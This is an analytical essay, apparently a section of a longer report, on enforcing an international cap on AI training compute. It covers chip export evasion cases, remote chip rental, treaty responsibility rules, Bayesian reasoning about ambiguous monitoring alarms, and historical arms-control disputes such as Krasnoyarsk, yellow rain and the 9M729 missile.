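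The case of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, involves a gap in the rules more than concealment. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023. Its Californian business then changed its name to Aivres and kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation that Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) summarises. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Prokerala reports that the hardware then went to China, while Asia Times says only that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which they could do from a data centre in another country.

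Accounts of who owns Aivres differ too. Asia Times calls it Inspur's subsidiary, but PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. The share matters because in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, extended the blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. If Inspur owned only one-third, Aivres would have escaped the rule unless other listed companies owned enough of the rest to reach 50%. The two governments soon suspended the rule as part of a one-year truce, after China retaliated by restricting rare-earth exports. A compute cap that relied on a fixed ownership share would encourage companies to stay just below it, so regulators should also check who chooses the managers and who uses the chips.

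American companies can also have Chinese owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found at least two such companies among Nvidia's customers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), some of these companies leased or sold chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

Few of the cases have reached a court, and fewer have produced a verdict. Fortune (2026), PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) and a December 2025 statement by the US Justice Department describe three that prosecutors have taken up. The Aivres case has prompted federal investigations, according to an AI-generated OECD summary, *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls*.

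| Case | What investigators or reporters allege | Furthest official step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It may have sent Nvidia chips to China | Blacklisting for risk of diversion, and an open criminal investigation (November 2026) |
| Aivres | It supplied Chinese customers while its blacklisted part-owner could not | Federal investigations |
| A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro | He ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company | Criminal charges, to which he pleaded not guilty (the case does not name the company as a defendant) |
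| Nine people in Taiwan, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro | They illegally exported AI servers to China | Criminal charges (August 2026) |
| A smuggling network that American investigators broke up | Its members illegally exported AI chips | One defendant awaiting sentence and two facing charges (December 2025) |

Most of these charges target individuals. An employer can say that its staff acted alone, and a government can say the same of a company. Either claim may be true, but a prosecutor or treaty inspector has to rule out both before attributing the violation to a state.

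The delays would do more damage under a compute cap. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. In that time, even Corvane's small warehouse could finish eight runs of 10^25 FLOP.

### Renting chips abroad

A company doesn't need to own or move any chips if it can rent them over the internet. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how Chinese companies do this. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. When Tan wrote in May, such deals were legal under American law, even for data centres inside the United States. (PC Gamer's account has the INF Tech chips going to China, but Tan's is that they stayed in Indonesia and the company used them remotely.)

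Tan thinks that INF Tech had enough chips to improve a leading model but far too few to train a new one. But it had more than enough to break a cap as low as the MIRI draft's. If a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.3 H100e, its 2,300 chips would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 13 hours and the 10^24 limit in five and a half days. Tencent's 15,000 chips would pass the higher limit in less than a day.

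A US rule restricting this trade took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export controls use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That may be low enough to hold back frontier developers, but 760 H100s could still perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres that operate as one. A company that rents from unconnected providers might look like a modest customer to each of them, and Tan warns that shell companies can conceal who the customer is.

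*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting. This resembles the duty to prevent harm, except that the United States alone would judge other countries' efforts.

Rented chips also split responsibility between governments. A Chinese company may rent chips in an Indonesian data centre from a Japanese cloud provider. Indonesia could say that it never knew what the company was computing, and China could say that nothing happened on its territory. Under a cap, the simplest remedy would be to make the host country responsible for monitoring the chips and the home country responsible for controlling the company. The rules on state responsibility allow this, because two states can be responsible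 for the same harm. If the host country is outside the agreement, the home country may be the only one with a duty to act.

### How a treaty could assign responsibility

Negotiators don't have to rely on the general rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state directly responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. States must authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. The American government was therefore responsible to other countries for Swarm's launch, even though it had refused permission.

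The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead requires each member to pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do. Each member must also apply those laws to its citizens abroad, but not necessarily to its companies abroad. A similar clause in a compute cap would keep a developer's managers liable if they moved to a country outside the agreement, unless they changed nationality. But six years after the convention came into force, many members had still not passed the necessary laws, so the members adopted an action plan.

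In the MIRI draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues want a stronger commitment than the NPT's because they think nobody anywhere can be allowed to succeed even once. Read literally, "prevents" would put a state in breach whenever a company evaded its controls, however hard the state had tried to stop it. But the ICJ read a similar promise in the Genocide Convention as a duty to make every reasonable effort. A final treaty should specify which duty it imposes, and whether "jurisdiction" covers a company that rents chips abroad.

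| Treaty | What the state must do | Does it answer for a company that deceives it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Authorise and supervise private activity | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Pass and enforce criminal laws | Not if it has done so properly |
| MIRI draft | Prohibit and prevent development | It depends on how strictly one reads "prevents" |

Direct responsibility looks best for a technology this dangerous because it removes the excuse that a company acted alone, but it has a serious drawback. If a government discovers that Corvane has secretly trained a forbidden model, reporting it would mean admitting to a treaty violation, so the government may prefer to say nothing and perhaps keep the model.

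The invented payoffs from earlier show how strong this temptation could be. Undetected cheating was worth 16 to a government, compliance 10 and detected cheating 2. If a government that reports Corvane suffers the same penalty as one that other states catch, reporting is worth 2. Concealment is then always at least as good, because its worst outcome is also worth 2. If the treaty instead treats a government that reports promptly as compliant, reporting is worth 10, and concealment is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is below 43%.

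A treaty could therefore hold states directly responsible for companies' violations of the cap, but excuse a government that reports a violation within a few days, shuts the project down and lets inspectors take the model and the evidence. To stop governments from using this excuse to hide their own projects, the treaty could deny it to any government that had funded the company's work or supplied its chips.

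## What happens when the evidence of cheating is ambiguous?

When monitors find signs of secret cheating on a compute cap, the accused state can deny everything, and the members may argue about the facts for years while the violation continues. If a state leaves the cap openly, the other members only have to decide how to respond. In three earlier arms control disputes, governments took six years to settle a true accusation, never settled one that was probably false, and let a treaty end while the facts of a third were still in dispute. A hidden training run might take only weeks, so the members of a cap would need to agree beforehand how much evidence justifies each response.

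### Why detection needs a response

In January 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after inspectors caught a violation. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that even a high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the argument at length.

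Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would hurt cautious violators more than reckless ones. The injured country could also restore the military position it would have had without the treaty. But a country that expects only this response gains if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses nothing if it is caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He preferred punishment that went further, such as a larger military build-up, although the injured country would have to pay for it and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

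In Gan's model, restarting the race only returns governments to where they were before the agreement, so the threat of it would hardly worry a government that sees little value in the agreement.

Iklé also thought the public had to see the evidence as "authoritative and impartial". An open exit meets that test. Nobody disputed, for example, that the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Secret cheating gives reluctant governments a reason to wait. As Roberts observes, they may find it easier to argue with Washington about the evidence than to help punish the violator, especially if the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

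### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. Monitors have a method that raises an alarm for 80% of cheats and for 10% of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, 50 states are cheating and 40 of them set off the alarm. The other 950 are honest, but 95 of them set it off too. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

Most alarms are false, although the method is fairly good, because honest states are so much more common than cheats.

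If monitors check all 135 suspects with a second method that has the same error rates, it will raise an alarm for 32 of the 40 cheats and about 9.5 of the 95 honest states. A second alarm therefore raises the chance that a state is cheating to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. If the second method finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%.

This works only if the methods are independent, meaning that whatever caused an error in the first doesn't make an error in the second more likely. Chip monitors could easily break this condition. If they use sales records both to count a state's chips and to estimate how much electricity those chips should need, one clerical error could set off both alarms. If the second method wrongly confirms half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, two alarms raise the chance of cheating only to 40%. If the second source just repeats the first, the chance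 stays at 30%.

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, citing four human sources. Nearly all of the American intelligence on the laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

The conclusion also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand.

| Chance of cheating before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two linked alarms |
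|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 76% |

Two governments can therefore see the same alarm, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the accused state probably cheated, because one trusted it more than the other did beforehand. Sharing the data doesn't remove this disagreement, but more independent evidence gradually reduces it.

### Krasnoyarsk, 1983 to 1989

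In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. But it allowed radars for tracking objects in space anywhere, and the Soviet Union said this was one.

The United States judged the case itself. A report that President Reagan sent to Congress called the radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984), and a year later his administration dropped the "almost certainly" (Reagan Library, 1985). American officials raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, where only the two parties sat and neither could overrule the other. The Soviet Union responded in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* with its own charge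 about a new American radar in Greenland.

Soviet officials knew that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced the wrong way. Katayev (1986) conceded this in an internal note of December 1986, and also recorded that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space tracking.

The following September, three American congressmen spent four hours at the site with staff and scientists and took about 1,000 photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they found shoddy concrete, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of work left. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", but the State Department disagreed.

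The visitors had mainly tested the administration's claim that the radar was meant to direct missile defences, and they were probably right to doubt it. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) retells the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, who later wrote that it was an early-warning radar. They said the government had built it inland because the permitted site in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure. But an early-warning radar in that place was still a violation. The administration gave its critics something to refute by adding a doubtful claim about the radar's purpose to a sound one about its position.

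Even a firm finding didn't lead to a response. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were still debating whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have let the United States suspend parts of the treaty. Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, sent Reagan a paper on the dispute (Powell, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Most officials thought the radar qualified, but no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Some feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988) reported that government agencies nevertheless favoured a declaration by three to two.

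The United States got its way by withholding new nuclear arms agreements, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. That August it declared them "impossible" until the radar came down (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

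The delay did little harm because the radar was unfinished and a nationwide defence would have needed much more than one radar. A state secretly training a model could finish long before such pressure had any effect.

### Yellow rain, never settled

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and using them in Afghanistan. Refugees from the Hmong, a highland people the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos, had described aircraft releasing a deadly yellow liquid that fell like rain. An American laboratory had reported finding such poisons on leaves from Cambodia.

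American investigators had samples of the yellow material from 1979, but nobody identified its main ingredient until January 1982, when a British scientist looked at some under a microscope and saw pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how researchers then worked out that the material was wild honeybee droppings. In March 1984, Meselson and two colleagues watched a swarm in Thailand cover an acre or more with droppings in a few minutes. Chinese villagers had mistaken a similar shower for poison in 1976.

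*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) explains why the investigation went wrong. Interviewers assumed that attacks had happened and asked leading questions. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former Hmong army officers, and military leaders there chose whom the Americans could question. The hundreds of reported attacks therefore amounted to far fewer independent reports. Refugees also collected most of the samples, so nobody could rule out contamination. An American army laboratory and a British one later tested about 150 samples in total and found no fungal poisons, although supporters of the accusation replied that the poisons might have decayed.

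Secrecy made the case harder to judge. US officials said they had compelling evidence that they couldn't release. One laboratory tested more than 250 control samples to see whether the poisons turned up where nobody had alleged an attack, but only a small fraction of the results became public. A Canadian team found the poisons in the blood of five out of 270 Thais who had reported no attack.

An international inquiry couldn't settle the matter either. The UN General Assembly voted for one in December 1980, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let the experts in. Two years later the experts reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them. Several countries investigated on their own and kept quiet about the results, partly because they feared damaging arms control talks.

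The United States has never withdrawn the charge. Katz and Singer reviewed declassified evidence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007) and concluded that it strongly, but not definitively, supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used. Meselson and Robinson consider the allegation discredited. Their case is much stronger on the yellow material itself, but it is harder to rule out that some refugees were exposed to another chemical, such as tear gas.

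The accusation also made later ones less credible. According to Roberts, many American allies decided that they couldn't trust the United States to keep its evidence straight. Yet the Soviet Union did have a huge secret biological weapons programme, as defectors later revealed. Reagan's 1984 report listed both that programme and the use of toxins as established facts, but called the radar only "almost certainly" a violation. American officials were therefore more confident about the toxin attacks than about the radar, even though they could never prove the attacks and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the radar violation.

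### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2008 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. American officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, as early as 2008. The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty. But it did not publicly name the missile until November 2017, and Russian officials complained that they couldn't answer such a vague charge.

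The Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, finally explained the evidence in November 2018. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range, as long as it used a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test might have looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

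Russia said its 9M729 missile could fly only 480 km, less than the 500 km at which the INF Treaty's ban began. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container, which proved nothing about range. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

NATO as a whole did not endorse the American finding that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty until December 2018, more than four years after the public accusation and well after Russia had begun deploying the missile. Secrecy contributed to the delay, because allied governments had to persuade their publics with little evidence they could show them. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, the treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise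 missile sixteen days later.

Krepon suspects that Russian generals wanted to recover weapons Gorbachev had given up, and that President Trump's willingness to leave the treaty let Russia share the blame for its collapse. He admits this is speculation. If he is right, the American response gave Russia what it wanted, because the missile was no longer illegal.

### Four kinds of ambiguous evidence about chips

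Missing chips are the simplest warning sign, but honest owners lose track of equipment too. Chips break, companies resell them and clerks make mistakes. If a country has 100,000 registered chips and 1% of the records are wrong, 1,000 chips are in doubt. That is more than 60 times the number of H100s the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside a declared facility. Inspectors could stop owners from falsely claiming that missing chips broke by making them hand in every dead chip.

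High electricity use is weaker evidence, because a building that draws 6 megawatts might hold 5,000 H100s, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Scher and Thiergart think power readings at declared sites would be more useful if the operator briefly showed inspectors its code, because inspectors could then learn what each kind of work looks like in the readings. Otherwise, an unexplained reading is little more than a reason to visit the site.

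A third warning sign is a model that performs much better than its declared training should allow. The developer might have trained it on hidden chips, but it might also have found a better algorithm or copied a rival's model. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer. If a partial rerun of the declared training shows that the records are genuine, the developer has complied, and the model's performance is evidence that the cap has become too loose.

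Inspectors may find an illegal project that the government blames on a rogue company. The violation is then clear, but the government's role isn't. The government's reaction gives other members some evidence. A government that shuts the site within a day and hands over the chips looks more innocent than one that asks for a month to investigate, though a guilty government could sacrifice a small project to protect a larger one.

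The Soviet radar and the Russian missile both exploited treaty exceptions, and a compute cap would have exceptions too. If it exempted safety research, for example, an accused state could describe a forbidden run as safety research, and the dispute would then be about the run's purpose rather than how many FLOP it used. A state could also split the work into steps that each looked legal, as in the missile tests. It might do several training runs just below the limit and later combine the results. Inspectors would therefore have to judge related projects together.

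### What counts as "unambiguous"?

Plan A estimates that China could secretly divert 1.5 million H100e before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate therefore depends on the American standard of proof as well as on Chinese skill. If "unambiguous" means at least 95% certain, a project that had set off two independent alarms would still count as hidden in the 5% example, because the United States would be only 77% sure. American officials could already suspect that some of those 1.5 million chips had been diverted. If the United States were willing to act on weaker evidence, China would have to hide fewer chips or hide them better.

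One critic of Plan A argues that its instruments can only supply evidence, which people must interpret under great pressure. Somebody has to decide whether a gap in the chip count is a mistake or part of a secret project. The threat of losing data centres may make deliberate cheating not worthwhile, but it doesn't stop officials from reading unclear evidence in the way that suits them. The critic points out that in the failures described in Plan A, the monitoring often works but the people in charge explain the warning away.

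Yellow rain shows that officials can also make the opposite mistake and see a violation because they expect one. The critic proposes a code of conduct that commits leaders to tell the truth, take responsibility and repair the harm they cause. That seems too weak by itself, since leaders who misread evidence usually believe what they are saying. Separating the people who assess the evidence from those with a stake in the answer would help more.

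### Ways to judge a suspected violation

A standing technical body could examine ambiguous evidence. Tucker concludes from the yellow rain case that investigators should agree on their methods before any accusation, record who has handled each sample, test control samples and send parts of each sample to independent laboratories. For chips, that might mean giving copies of the same power readings to two teams that don't share their results. Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the parties run jointly, and wants outsiders to test its methods and publish how uncertain the results are. Without these steps, he warns, opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable form of evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

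But a technical body can't make governments act on what it finds. In October 2017 a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found Syria responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate the next month. Joint bodies without outside members may not even reach a finding. One US defence secretary called the Standing Consultative Commission "a diplomatic carpet" for hiding Soviet violations. The MIRI draft's Executive Council could also fail to reach a finding, because it decides by consensus. Letting the technical staff publish their findings without a vote would be safer.

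Agreed thresholds would allow inspections without anyone accusing a state of cheating. A treaty could say that inspectors will visit whenever 1,000 chips have been missing for a week. Thresholds also control the number of false alarms. If inspectors check honest states 200 times a year, a 10% false-alarm rate produces 20 false alarms. Suppose a stricter test cut the rate to 1% but caught only 60% of cheats instead of 80%. In the example with a 5% prior chance, a single alarm would mean a 76% chance of cheating, but twice as many cheats would escape. A state could keep its missing chips just below 1,000, so inspectors should make some visits at random.

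Challenge inspections let one member demand a quick look at a suspicious site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote against it within 12 hours. These inspections are hard to block, yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, or a retaliatory inspection demand. A compute cap could make challenge inspections routine by giving each member a yearly quota of them.

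A refusal to admit inspectors can be weak evidence of cheating, because honest states have secrets too. Suppose the initial chance that a state is cheating is 5%, and that 90% of cheats and 60% of honest states would refuse. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating to only about 7%. A treaty that offered a way to protect secrets would make refusals more informative. If only 10% of honest states still refused, and cheats refused as often as before, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating to about 32%.

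The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that many governments have no satellites or spies and depend on international bodies for evidence. Intelligence from the United States or China would often be the first sign of a hidden project, but each country has an interest in accusing the other. Inspectors could use this intelligence to choose where to look, but base their findings only on what they saw or measured there. This would protect sources and keep inspectors from counting one agency's suspicion twice.

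### False accusation or delay?

Tucker suggests using different standards of proof for different purposes. Evidence that cheating is more likely than not may be enough to express concern or ask for an inspection, but sanctions should require something closer to the proof a criminal court demands. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official whom he quotes, objects that rigid standards would let violators escape any penalty, because intelligence is never complete.

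No single standard of evidence suits every response. Suppose a response does harm H if the state is innocent and brings benefit B if it is guilty. The response is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above H ÷ (H + B), and that threshold varies from one response to another. The values in the table are invented.

| Response | Harm if innocent | Benefit if guilty | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
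| Inspection at short notice | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Stopping chip exports to the state | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Resuming training above the cap | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Destroying the state's data centres | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

By these numbers, a single alarm in the 5% example justifies only an inspection. Two independent alarms would justify an export ban and, just barely, resuming training, but two linked alarms would not justify even the ban. An inspection does so little harm to an innocent state that it can be worthwhile even when the probability of cheating is well below Tucker's standard of more likely than not.

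Governments have sometimes taken severe action on weak evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said had made a nerve agent for Osama bin Laden. It publicly cited one soil sample, which no neutral laboratory had confirmed. Under Plan A, a mistake like this could lead one country to destroy another's data centres, and the other to retaliate in kind.

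Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. The covert project in Plan A's scenario would need 58 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the first alarm came on day 20 and a second came 30 days later, the other members would have only eight days left before the run finished. Eight days is much shorter than any response window in Gan's main example, so they would have to begin modest, reversible measures after the first alarm. Daley also wants a rapid way to challenge a suspected violator, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

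At a declared site, members could agree to switch off the suspected chips for 72 hours after any credible alarm while inspectors investigate. In the example, about 70% of these shutdowns would affect honest operators, so the treaty should compensate them. Members can't switch off chips they haven't found, but they could respond to a suspected hidden project with the same recounts and interviews that a notice of withdrawal would trigger.

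A patient cheat can try to get around graduated responses by keeping the evidence below the level that would trigger the next step. A treaty could reduce this problem by counting unexplained anomalies together. For example, a state that failed to explain three separate anomalies in a year would face closer inspection, even if none of them proved anything alone. Inspectors would have to check that the three didn't share a cause, or they could repeat the mistake investigators made with yellow rain.
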